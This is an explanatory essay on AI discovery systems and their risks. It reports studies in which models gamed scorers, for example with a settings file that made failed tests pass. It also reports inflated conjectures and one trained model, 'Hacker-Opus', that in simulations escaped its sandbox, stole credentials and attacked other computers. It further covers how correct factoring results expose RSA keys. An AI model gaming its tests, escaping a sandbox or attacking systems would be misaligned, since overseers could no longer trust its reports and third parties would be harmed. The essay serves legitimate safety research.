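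Ending a session erases any plan that existed only in the agent's context. A plan in the agent's notes survives, but people can read and delete it. AgentDiscover also records which earlier candidates and files an agent opened, so people can compare that record with what the agent reports using.

Written advice alone can have a large effect on how later agents search. In AgentDiscover, an optional second agent reads the records of past sessions and writes advice on how to search. Farahbakhsh and colleagues tested this by copying a search at 15 points and giving the advice to only one of the two copies. The next agent beat the previous best score within two candidates in 73% of cases with advice, against 33% without it. The advice helped here, but bad advice could spread in the same way. Farahbakhsh and colleagues did not analyse which strategies the agents used, and good scores don't show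 what else the agents may have tried.

### How cheating spreads through stored text

A model can pick up cheating from examples even when its weights are frozen. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) first trained small models on programming problems with a flawed scorer. The models learned to cheat, for instance by adding a settings file that made failed tests appear as passes. The researchers then showed programs from these models, always taken from different problems, as examples to a second group of models whose weights did not change.

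The results varied widely between models. After seeing ten examples from a model that used the settings-file trick, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 84.9% of its submissions, Claude Opus 5 in 17.4% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. Llama 3.3 70B never copied the trick from programs, but it cheated on 16% of problems at its first attempt when the cheating model wrote plans in ordinary language for it to carry out. This matters for agent-run search, where agents leave each other both programs and notes.

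A simple model shows when cheating would spread through an archive. Suppose a small fraction x of the passing programs cheat, and each prompt shows k programs chosen at random. A prompt then includes a cheating program with probability of about kx. If the model copies the trick with probability θ when it sees one, and solves the problem honestly with probability u when it sees none, the fraction of cheating programs in the next round is about

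(kθ/u) × x.

Cheating spreads if kθ/u is greater than 1, where k is the number of programs per prompt and u is the fraction of attempts in which the model solves the problem. With k = 2 and θ = 0.1, a problem solved half the time gives 0.4, so cheating dies out. A problem solved one time in 20 gives 4, so cheating quadruples each round while it is still rare. Cheating is a greater risk on hard problems because there are fewer honest solutions to dilute the dishonest ones.

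FunSearch accepted any valid cap set, however small, so programs that used no tricks would have been plentiful. But its search favoured high-scoring programs instead of choosing at random, which would have helped any program that used a trick to raise its score. A scorer that detected the trick would keep that program out of the archive.

Feedback can also encourage cheating. GPT-5.5 almost never copied the settings-file trick in its first submission. When Hu and colleagues returned error reports and let it try again, it cheated at least once in 24.9% of the cases where its first attempt had failed. An agent-run system returns feedback after every submission, so tests of a model's first answer may underestimate how often it will cheat in such a system.

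These experiments are strong evidence that strategies can pass between models through text, but weak evidence of wider aims, because a model may copy a strategy without acquiring a new aim. Hu and colleagues suggest that the settings file spread easily because it looked like ordinary testing equipment.

### Training the model during the search

TTT-Discover trains a model on one problem while the model looks for a solution. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. In each of 50 steps, the model made 512 attempts in eight groups of 64, with every attempt in a group starting from the same earlier solution. The attempts' scores then determined how the model's weights changed.

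This is a form of reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely if it earns a high score. Reinforcement learning usually tries to raise the average score, but a search needs only one excellent result, so TTT-Discover puts extra weight on the best attempts. An attempt with score R gets the weight

w = e^(βR) / (average of e^(βR) over the group),

where β controls how strongly the method favours the best. Training makes an attempt more likely if w is above 1 and less likely if w is below 1. Suppose β is 3 and four attempts score 1, 1, 1 and 2. The first three get weights of about 0.17 and the last gets about 3.48. A separate penalty discourages the model from moving far from its original behaviour.

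The same formula would magnify a successful hack. If one attempt in a group of 64 exploited a flaw in the scorer to get an enormous score, its weight would approach 64 and the others would approach zero. TTT-Discover adjusts β to limit how far the model moves at each step, which would reduce the effect. In frozen search, people could delete the hacked program from the archive, but here the hack would also have changed the model.

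A run costs about $500. Yuksekgonul and colleagues regard the trained model only as a means to one solution, so people can keep the solution and discard the new weights, along with any aims the training may have produced.

However, a researcher may have good reason to keep the weights and reuse the trained model. In *ThetaEvolve*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) trained much smaller models in a similar way on problems such as packing 26 circles into a square. The trained models made faster progress than the originals, even on problems they had not trained on. Training on a single problem can therefore teach a model something general.

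Skill at improving programs carried over in that study, but skill is different from an aim. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* shows that models with similar skill at finding exploits can differ in their inclination to use them. After training on examples of exploits, two models each found about 35% of a set of new exploit types when told to look for them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS 20B still used exploits in about 25% of cases, while Qwen 3 32B did so in fewer than 5%.

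Training on a score can also reduce the variety of what a model proposes. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), a model learned to propose research ideas that scored well when a computer tested them. Late in training, two ideas accounted for 119 of the 128 sampled. The average score had risen but the best had not. The model had settled on safe choices, which is bad for discovery but is not evidence of a wider aim.

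### What training on hackable tasks has produced

Emergent misalignment occurs when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. The essay *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a well-known example, in which a model trained to write insecure code also advised a bored user to try random expired medicines.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar effect from reward hacking in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. Yudelson and Ivanov summarise the work in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. The Anthropic team first trained a model on invented documents describing ways to cheat, then used reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from the company's own training. The model learned to cheat on these tasks. In separate tests, it also pretended to share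 its developers' values, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged work.

Three measures reduced the wider misbehaviour: preventing the cheating, giving the model safety training on a wide variety of situations, and inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable, so that it does not learn to cheat in defiance of its instructions. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that training a model beforehand on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating as compatible with good behaviour did not give the same protection.

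Other researchers have found much weaker effects. The UK's AI Security Institute repeated the Anthropic experiment with open models, which cheated reliably but became misaligned only sometimes. Yudelson and Ivanov left out the invented documents and let the models discover cheating for themselves. One of their models, gpt-oss-120b, which is also the model in TTT-Discover, often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating. It also cheated on some new kinds of task, but showed almost no other misbehaviour. In *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026), a Qwen model that learned cheating from 605 examples gave misaligned answers at most 1.4% of the time, compared with 0.45% for the original model.

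It is unclear why the results differ. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that the invented documents may teach a model to treat cheating as a single trait of a malicious character. Their models could become broadly misaligned, and did when trained directly on examples of bad behaviour. Their reinforcement learning may also have been too weak to have the same effect.

The most worrying results come from Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. They trained a large Claude model, nicknamed Hacker-Opus, on 80 of Anthropic's training environments known to be hackable. In simulations based on real incidents, it broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' computers to get the answers to a test. Before this training, the model never made such attacks. Yet Hacker-Opus behaved well without a clear grader, and the researchers found no evidence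 that it tried to preserve itself or to gain reward beyond the current task.

Hacker-Opus seems to have had a narrow aim and very few limits on how it would pursue it. This fits Bostrom's warning that even a modest goal can give an agent reasons to take drastic steps. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that telling Hacker-Opus it would be graded, and making the grader visible, was enough to get it to do things it otherwise refused. This matters for discovery systems because they always have a grader.

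### Testing for reward-seeking

A model that wants to solve the problem is hard to tell apart from one that wants a high score. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to distinguish them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

Researchers train two copies of a model on invented documents. The first copy learns that the grader rewards finishing the task while the company's leaders prefer honesty. The second learns that the grader rewards honesty while the leaders prefer finishing the task. Both copies then face a coding task that they can finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. If the model ignores the grader, the first copy has no reason to break the promise more often than the second.

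The researchers applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, a gap of 78 percentage points. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, a gap of 16 points. The gap is more informative than either figure alone because all the documents discussed honesty, which seems to have made the models more honest overall.

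This is the best evidence that reinforcement learning can change what a model aims at. It came from ordinary capability training rather than from tasks chosen for their flaws, although any large set of training tasks is likely to include some with flawed scorers. The researchers also tested gpt-oss-120b. The unmodified model shifted its behaviour towards the grader's preferences by 33 points on average, and after training on reward hacking it shifted by 86.

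The 33-point figure also matters for frozen search, because freezing a proposer's weights preserves any reward-seeking it already has. OpenAI cites evaluations of Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as part of its evidence that versions of several leading models reason about graders without being prompted to.

### One problem compared with many

In theory, training on a single problem should encourage reward-seeking less than training on many. *Physics of RL* describes a toy model in which an AI can earn reward either by learning methods specific to each task or by working out what the grader rewards and supplying it. Reinforcement learning strengthens whichever approach earns more.

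Thinking about the grader can help with many different tasks, so practice in one may carry over to the others. Suppose training on each task strengthens this habit in every other task by a tenth as much as in the task itself. With 101 tasks, the push towards reward-seeking in any one of them would be 1 + 100 × 0.1 = 11 times as strong as with that task alone. A trick that worked for only one task would get no reinforcement from the other 100. *Physics of RL* therefore predicts that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, as long as thinking about the grader helps on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as task-specific methods do.

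Reward-seeking can still win on a single task in the toy model if it starts out more effective than the specific method or improves much faster. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* also describes a "rich-get-richer" effect, which would favour habits that are already common when training begins. A model like gpt-oss-120b, which already has some tendency to follow the grader, might therefore develop that tendency further even when trained on one problem. These are simplified models, and *Physics of RL* warns against taking its details too seriously.

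An exact, isolated scorer should reduce the risk further. The studies of emergent misalignment trained models on tasks that rewarded cheating, whereas a sound cap set scorer gives no reward for cheating. It could still reward a model for caring about the score, if the model thinks about the scorer and then finds a larger cap set.

The short length of a search is less reassuring, because TTT-Discover trains for 50 steps and the experiments in *Shallow Beliefs* used only 24, though with hints about how to cheat. Reading the model's reasoning may not show whether it has wider aims, either. The UK institute found that penalising a model for moving away from its original behaviour can make its written reasoning describe what it does less faithfully. TTT-Discover uses such a penalty, but ThetaEvolve does not.

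A single search with a sound scorer seems less likely to create wider aims than the varied training that produced the proposer. This is an inference from studies of other kinds of training, none of which measured reward-seeking before and after training on one mathematical problem.

### An experiment on one problem

Researchers could test this directly by combining TTT-Discover's training with the measurement that Højmark and colleagues developed, because both have worked with gpt-oss-120b. They would train separate copies of the model under four conditions, with the same total number of attempts in each.

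| | Exact, isolated scorer | Scorer with a known flaw |
|---|---|---|
| One mathematical problem | Condition A | Condition B |
| Many mathematical problems | Condition C | Condition D |

Packing 26 circles into a square would be a suitable single problem. The exact scorer would check the circles' positions and add up the radii itself, while the flawed one would use the program's reported total without checking it. *Physics of RL* proposes a similar comparison between one training task and many, but not in a mathematical setting.

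The researchers would measure how far the model's behaviour follows its beliefs about the grader, both before and after training. They would also give it tasks outside mathematics, with and without a visible grader. One useful test, which Yudelson and Ivanov have already used, gives a model a chance to acquire more processors than it should have.

If reward-seeking stayed near its starting level in condition A but rose in B, the flaw in the scorer would be the likely cause. If it rose in C but not in A, variety would matter even with sound scorers. A clear rise in A would be the most important result, because it would mean that optimising for a single exact score can widen a model's aims.

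The experiment would need several runs of each condition, because training results vary by chance. Five runs of each would cost about $10,000 at TTT-Discover's prices, plus the measurements. If each rate came from 300 samples, sampling error alone could move the measured change in a single run by up to about 11 percentage points either way, so a small rise would be easy to miss without averaging over runs.

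A version for agent-run search would not change the model's weights. Researchers would give new agents the notes from a search with either a sound or a flawed scorer, then compare the agents' behaviour on the same tests. They would need to repeat either version with other models, since Hu and colleagues found cheating rates from near zero to over 80% among models that had read the same kind of examples.

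## Whether correct results can do harm outside mathematics

A correct result can do damage once somebody uses it, even if the scorer is exact and secure and the proposer has no goal beyond its task. The case for relying on a fixed scorer depends on correct results being harmless, and factoring is the clearest counterexample.

### A perfect scorer for a dangerous problem

Factoring a number means finding smaller whole numbers that multiply to give it. Someone who tried to factor 8051 by testing the primes in order would fail 22 times before reaching 83. Checking that 83 × 97 = 8051 takes one multiplication. The scorer only has to check that the two numbers are whole, greater than 1, and multiply to 8051. It has no gaps between test points and no formal statement to misread.

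The encryption system RSA depends on this difference between finding and checking. The owner of a key chooses two secret primes and publishes their product N and another number e. Anyone can then encrypt a message m by calculating the remainder when mᵉ is divided by N. If N is 8051 and e is 5, the message 10 becomes 3388, the remainder when 100,000 is divided by 8051.

Anyone who knows the two primes can reverse the encryption. They calculate (83 − 1) × (97 − 1) = 7872 and then find a number d, here 3149, for which 5d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7872. Raising 3388 to the power 3149 and taking the remainder on division by 8051 gives back 10. Correctly factoring 8051 therefore allows someone to decrypt every message sent with that key.

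A scoring function that checks a factorisation of N would return the same score whether N came from a puzzle or a bank's RSA key. One factorisation exposes only one key, but FunSearch and AlphaEvolve return programs. A program that quickly factored random numbers of the size RSA uses would factor other people's keys just as quickly, even if the tests included no real keys.

### The factoring records of September 2026

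In the RSA Factoring Challenges, which began in 1991, researchers try to factor published numbers. *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020) reports that a French and American team factored an 829-bit number from the challenges in 2020, using the equivalent of 2,700 years of computing on one processor core.

Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition broke that record on 3 September 2026 by factoring RSA-260, which has 862 bits. Scientific American initially reported that Lu seemed to have used no AI, but his later technical account described how the company's Devin coding agents helped write and tune the software, according to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*. The computation used a known algorithm and about $414,000 of computing, and Lu estimated that the work had cut the cost of its longest stage about tenfold. Later that month, Steve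 Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with help from Claude and up to 2,048 graphics chips, as Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People* (2026) reports.

Neither record threatens the 2,048-bit keys in common use. Cook's *New RSA number factored* rates an 862-bit key at 74 bits of security, meaning it takes roughly 2⁷⁴ steps to break. The US standards institute NIST rates a 2,048-bit key at 112 bits, so breaking one takes about 275 billion times as much work. The records also help defenders. Nadia Heninger, who worked on the 2020 computation, said researchers need such results to keep their advice on key sizes up to date.

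Even a correct theorem about factoring can have no practical effect. In November 2026, Google reported that its agent system Cogentic had found a proof of a better guarantee of how long factoring takes, which would improve on a result from 1992, according to Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026). Google had not yet released the files that would let other people check the proof by computer. Mathematicians write such guarantees as

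L_N[a, c] = exp(c × (ln N)ᵃ × (ln ln N)¹⁻ᵃ),

leaving out smaller terms. The 1992 guarantee was L_N[1/2, 1] and the new one would be L_N[1/3, 105]. The smaller exponent wins eventually, but the constant 105 is so large that, on these leading terms, the new guarantee would be better only for numbers with more than about 18 trillion digits. A 2,048-bit key has 617 digits. If the proof is correct, a proof checker would accept it on exactly the same terms as a proof of something devastating.

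### Weaknesses in deployed cryptography

AI systems had been finding weaknesses in cryptography for months before December 2026, and their developers published the early results. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported better attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected a system in use. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*, each attack cost about $100,000 in computing. The HAWK attack took 60 hours, although experts had examined the scheme for over two years. In November, Google DeepMind's agents improved the best known attack on retired 1,024-bit RSA keys by a factor of 1,600, according to the Russian-language article *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026).

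Practical cryptographic attacks are the results most likely to hurt somebody, and they can also be the easiest to verify. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anyone can check a full attack by running the code and seeing whether it recovers keys. A subtle speed-up is harder to check, even with a formal proof. An exact scorer therefore works very well for practical attacks.

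The first official warning about cryptography in current use came on 2 December, when the National Security Agency (NSA) said that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some systems. It called these discoveries, together with progress in quantum computing, a "significant threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses as AI and quantum computing threaten*. In a separate statement with two other US agencies, the NSA said that recent advances in AI did not pose an "immediate and widespread threat". That statement did not name the affected systems, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*.

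On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public.

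OpenAI and Anthropic promptly reported the findings to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, said that his company had also been "briefed on something" beforehand, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*. OpenAI and Anthropic have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

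The discoveries are strong evidence that correct mathematics can do harm, because two competing companies and the US government treated true mathematical statements as too dangerous to publish. They are not evidence about the safety of searching with a fixed scorer, because neither company has explained publicly how its models made them, and nothing in the public accounts shows that such a search was used.

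Even a bare announcement lets other codebreakers know that there is something to find. The provability oracle would have the same problem if people asked it whether a cipher had a weakness. Its one-bit answer could help an attacker even if it were correct and free of any influence from the AI.

### AlphaEvolve inside Google

Google began using AlphaEvolve on its own computers before announcing the system. These uses show that a narrow search can have far-reaching effects, though none of them is harmful in the way a broken cipher would be.

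The first was a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine can run out of memory while many of its processors sit idle, which strands them. Novikov and colleagues describe a rule that gives each available machine the score

−(c + m + m/c + c/m),

where c is the share of the machine's free processing power that the job needs and m is the share of its free memory. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 4 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 4 processors and 8 gigabytes free has c = m = 0.5 and scores −3. A machine with 10 processors and 5 gigabytes free has c = 0.2 and m = 0.8 and scores −5.25. The rule prefers the first machine, because the job would leave the second with eight free processors and only 1 gigabyte of memory.

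AlphaEvolve's scorer ran candidate rules in a simulation based on past workloads. Google then tested the highest-scoring rule on recent workloads that the search had not used, and installed it throughout its data centres. On average, the rule recovers 0.7% of the company's total computing capacity, which would otherwise go unused.

AlphaEvolve also simplified a circuit in Google's AI chips (TPUs) by removing unnecessary bits. The designers checked the change, and other design tools later found the same improvement independently. In another project, AlphaEvolve made FlashAttention, a widely used component of language models, 32% faster for one configuration.

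By May 2026, AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. In DeepMind's impact report from that month, Novikov and colleagues describe several further gains:

- It found better rules for managing cached data in two days, where earlier work had taken people months.
- It reduced the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage by 20%.
- It suggested ways of compiling software that cut the storage the software needs by nearly 9%.

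Davis called the gains announced in 2025 impressive, but thought Google had published too little for him to assess them in depth.

### A search that speeds up its own proposer

One of these projects affected AlphaEvolve itself, which uses Google's Gemini language models as its proposer. Training Gemini requires an enormous number of matrix multiplications, and a program called a kernel divides each one into smaller blocks that suit the chip. AlphaEvolve searched for better rules for choosing block sizes, and its scorer measured the kernel's running time on real TPUs. The search could not change the underlying calculation, so a bad rule could slow the kernel but not make its answers wrong.

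The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. This creates a feedback loop in which AlphaEvolve speeds up Gemini's training, and a better Gemini could then make AlphaEvolve's searches more effective. The loop runs from one generation of Gemini to the next, because AlphaEvolve does not retrain Gemini during a search, and people have to install the kernel and train the next version.

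So far the measured effect is small, equivalent to finishing a 100-day training run one day sooner. If 23% faster means 1.23 times the speed, the kernel's running time fell by about 19%. A 1% overall saving then implies that the kernel took up about 5% of training time. Even cutting its running time to zero would have saved no more than that. The 2026 report includes no newer figure for Gemini's training.

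Whether the loop could grow depends on how much each gain contributes to the next. Suppose the first gain is g and each later gain is r times the one before. If r is less than 1, the total approaches

g + gr + gr² + … = g/(1 − r).

With g = 1% and r = 0.5, the gains total only 2%. They would keep growing only if r were more than 1, meaning that a training run that was 1% cheaper would have to lead to a further saving of more than 1% that Google would not have found otherwise. Cheaper training alone seems unlikely to do that.

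The saving in engineers' time may matter more. According to the white paper, AlphaEvolve cut the time needed to optimise the kernel from several months to days, though Novikov and colleagues gave the starting figure as "weeks" when they announced the system. Either way, engineers could attempt many more improvements in a year. Less polished code may also leave more room for improvement. The payments company Klarna, for example, used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models. That model was not AlphaEvolve's proposer, so the gain did not feed back into the search.

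### People choose the problems and the uses

One reply is that none of these effects came from the search alone. Google's engineers chose to work on scheduling and chips, and they tested each result before using it. For FlashAttention, human experts confirmed that the final code was correct for every possible input. For scheduling, Google preferred AlphaEvolve to another method partly because people could read and debug the rule it produced. AlphaEvolve can also serve protective purposes. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies it to a form of encryption that lets computers work on data without decrypting it.

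This is a good reply for a careful organisation that keeps control of its results, but it is weaker when many people have access. *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) reports that Google made AlphaEvolve generally available in July 2026, so outside customers now choose problems too. The US agencies expect advanced AI capabilities to reach cybercriminals and hostile states. If several groups can find the same weakness, a group that withholds it only gains time for repairs.

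The repairs may take years, and for some data they will come too late. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read once they can. Someone who recorded a message in 2020 could use a later discovery to decrypt it, even if its owner had since replaced the key. A withheld method also has to stay secret, and CBS News points out that thieves could steal it from an AI company.

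People could avoid some of these problems by not starting the search. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. The companies appear to have continued. They argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. The argument is plausible, but it depends on defenders using that time and on the findings not leaking first.

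The reply also depends on people considering the wider effects of a result when they decide whether to use it. Those effects are hard to miss with factoring. But with a faster kernel, an engineer would naturally check that it runs correctly and saves time. The engineer could approve a 1% saving without addressing the much larger question of whether Google should train more capable models sooner.

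## Systems that choose their own problems

People's choice of problems is an important safeguard against harmful results, but some systems choose their own problems. People still set a fixed checker, which rejects wrong answers as before. But the system's rule for choosing problems now matters as much as the checker, and it is usually easier to exploit.

### AM and its rules of interest

Programs that choose their own problems are much older than language models. *AM* (Lenat, 1976) described a program that developed new mathematical concepts by following many rules of thumb. AM represented concepts as short programs and modified them to make new ones. It kept an agenda of possible tasks, each with reasons why it seemed worthwhile, and repeatedly carried out the task at the top. Other rules rated its discoveries for usefulness and "interestingness", as Lenat and Brown explain in *Why AM and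 Eurisko Appear to Work*.

The program AM began with about a hundred incomplete concepts from elementary set theory, such as union. Lenat's *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* (1977) reports that in one hour it rediscovered hundreds of common concepts, including the natural numbers and arithmetic. AM also found unique factorisation, the theorem that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way, but only as a conjecture, because it could not prove anything.

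AM's boundary was almost the reverse of FunSearch's. People wrote the rules for choosing problems, but no checker tested the results. The rules probably kept AM close to familiar mathematics. Lenat counted only two of its ideas as new, and he recognised that he might have unconsciously written rules that led to ideas he already knew.

Lenat and Brown thought AM's main limitation was that it could not find new rules for the fields it uncovered. Lenat's next program, Eurisko, tried to find such rules. Haase (1987) observed in *Discovery Systems* that no generation of automated super-mathematicians had followed.

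### Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, replaced rules of interest with a reward for difficulty. A single language model writes programming puzzles and learns by solving them. Its only starting example was a program that returns its input unchanged. Each round has five steps:

1. The model sees a few earlier puzzles and writes a different program, together with an input.
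2. A code executor runs the program. It rejects programs that crash, return nothing, use certain risky software packages or give different outputs on two runs. For the rest, the output becomes part of the puzzle.
3. The system hides one part of the puzzle. The model has to predict the output, find an input that gives a known output, or reconstruct the program from a description and some examples.
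4. The executor checks each answer by running the code.
5. The model earns separate rewards for writing puzzles and for solving them, and both change its weights.

Suppose the program multiplies two whole numbers and rejects 1 as an input. Given 83 and 97, the executor returns 8051. Predicting that output takes an easy multiplication, but finding an input that gives 8051 requires factoring it. Neither puzzle needs a person to supply the answer.

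The reward for writing a puzzle depends on s, the fraction of attempts in which the model solves it:

- r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1
- r = 1 − s otherwise.

If the model solves a puzzle in 2 of 8 attempts, s is 0.25 and the reward is 0.75. The reward would be 0.875 for one success and 0.125 for seven. It is zero if the model always or never solves the puzzle.

The highest reward goes to a puzzle that the model solves only once, but such puzzles are risky to write because eight failures earn nothing. If the model has probability p of solving a puzzle at each attempt, the average reward over eight attempts is

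(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸.

The first term is the average of 1 − s, and the second removes the cases where every attempt fails. The average reward is highest, at about 0.65, when p is about 0.26, meaning that the model solves the puzzle roughly one time in four. As the model improves, it has to write harder puzzles to earn the same reward, so its choice of problems keeps changing even though the formula is fixed.

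The method raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics tests and from 56.6% to 61.6% on coding tests. The model's combined average was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model, which had trained on problems people collected.

Rewarding the model for its choice of puzzles helped only a little. In a test on another 7-billion-parameter model, the full method raised the combined average from 39.8% to 46.8%. When the model wrote puzzles but earned rewards only for solving them, it reached 45.4%. Developers could drop the reward for difficulty and keep about four-fifths of the gain, at least for this model.

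Zhao and colleagues also reported what they called an "uh-oh moment". While designing a puzzle, a version based on Llama-3.1-8B wrote in its reasoning that the aim was "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The instructions had asked for a difficult puzzle to serve as an IQ test, so the passage may just be an alarming description of the task and is weak evidence of a wider aim. But the researchers saw several worrying passages from this model and concluded that such systems still need oversight.

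The code executor also has practical weaknesses. It blocks certain packages, but AgentDiscover found that programs could get around a similar filter. It also runs each program twice to check for randomness, which is a weak test. A program that gave one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time would pass with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%. The model's instructions forbid random functions, but the check would miss many of them.

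### Provers that write their own conjectures

In pure mathematics, a proof checker can replace the code executor. One model writes conjectures, another tries to prove them, and both learn from the results. Minimo, a system from 2024, started with an untrained model and only the axioms of a subject such as arithmetic or group theory. It aimed for conjectures that were difficult but provable, and they became harder as its proving improved.

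In *STP*, Dong and Ma (2025) used language models to write and prove conjectures, and trained the conjecture writer on statements that the prover could barely prove. Their system proved 28.5% of the statements in the LeanWorkbook collection, more than double the previous best of 13.1%. *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (2025) describes a similar loop that rediscovered a research-level theorem, although the paper acknowledges that the results it highlights were fairly natural to conjecture.

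A proof checker does not stop a system's conjectures from becoming pointless. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, report that Minimo's conjectures grew longer and more complicated instead of deeper. STP needed filters to remove artificially complicated statements.

Their theory helps explain why counting theorems is misleading. They picture theorems as points in a network and link two theorems if every prover under consideration is about as likely to prove one as the other. The conjecture writer moves at random along the links, and the prover trains on the theorems it reaches. If the network is well enough connected, the number of theorems the prover can prove grows exponentially. At 10% a round, for example, it would be nearly 14,000 times as large after 100 rounds. But the new theorems could all be increasingly complicated arithmetic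 problems.

Chen and Li therefore propose favouring variety, measured by how many theorems lie within a few links of ones the prover can already prove. A prover that can prove six theorems spread over two regions of the network would score higher than one that can prove six close together. This should discourage a system from producing variations on one theme, but it could still spread through many uninteresting regions.

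### How a conjecture writer exploits its reward

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence of how reward hacking can occur even with a sound checker. The team wanted a prover to solve as many of 3,323 Lean problems as possible. Most of the problems were translated from a collection of school and undergraduate mathematics. For each unsolved problem, a second model wrote a simpler, related conjecture for the prover to practise on.

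When this model's reward depended only on difficulty, more than 80% of its conjectures eventually had conclusions made of statements joined by "or", compared with under 10% of the target problems. The conclusions also became nearly ten times as long as those of the target problems.

An "or" statement is true if any of its parts is true. For example, "7 is prime or every even number is a square" is a theorem. A prover has to work out which part is true, so adding false alternatives can make a statement harder to prove without making it deeper.

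The proof checker worked correctly throughout. It stopped the prover from earning rewards with false proofs, but it did not affect the separate reward for writing conjectures. Letting a system choose its problems therefore gives it a second score to exploit, even if the original scorer is perfect.

Bailey and colleagues added a judge model that scored each conjecture for its relevance to the target problem and its clarity. They multiplied this score by the reward for difficulty. If the prover solved a convoluted conjecture in 2 of 8 attempts and the judge gave it 0.2, the reward would be 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15. A clearer conjecture that was solved in 4 of 8 attempts and scored 0.9 would earn 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. They also gave no reward for the easiest 30% of conjectures in each round. The conjectures then stayed close to the target problems in length and form.

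With this method, a 7-billion-parameter prover solved more of the problems after 200 rounds than a related 671-billion-parameter model did with four attempts per problem.

The judge depended heavily on people, who ran a long trial, read the conjectures and rewrote its instructions to penalise the flaws they saw. The judge improved the conjectures far more than the prover. Removing it lowered the prover's estimated eventual success rate by only 1.6 points, from 67.1% to 65.5%, and the researchers treat differences below 1.1 points with caution.

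The target problems seem to have mattered more than the judge. When Bailey and colleagues removed both, the system wrote many difficult conjectures but did no better than a prover trained only on the original problems. Absolute Zero improved without targets, but it started from general models, which may have had more to gain from any sound practice than the specialist prover Bailey and colleagues started from.

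A simpler precaution is to stop training the conjecture writer, as Google DeepMind did with AlphaProof. A frozen writer cannot learn to exploit its reward. In this experiment, though, the prover soon mastered the kinds of problem that the frozen writer produced. It solved fewer target problems than it did with a trained writer, even one without the judge.

### Learning what mathematicians find interesting

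Difficulty is a poor substitute for mathematical interest, so some researchers have tried to learn a better measure. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) introduces FERMAT, an environment in which a program develops a theory from a few basic concepts. FERMAT has nine rules for making definitions, four for making conjectures, and an automatic prover. The interest measure, a short Python program, scores each new concept or statement and guides what the system develops next.

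People wrote all 243 of AM's rules by hand. In FERMAT, a language model writes interest measures and an evolutionary search improves them, much as FunSearch improved priority functions. A fixed scorer grades each measure. For number theory, it counts how many items on a list the system reaches in 60 seconds. People took the list's 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from an introductory textbook. A similar list for finite fields has 67 items.

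The table shows the average number of items reached. EvoAbstract is a version of FunSearch that also saves useful pieces of code for later measures.

| Starting concepts | Random choices | Best single hand-written measure | FunSearch | EvoAbstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero, next number, equality | 4.68 | 8.23 | 10.23 | 9.62 |
| Basic arithmetic | 4.44 | 8.55 | 22.41 | 23.98 |
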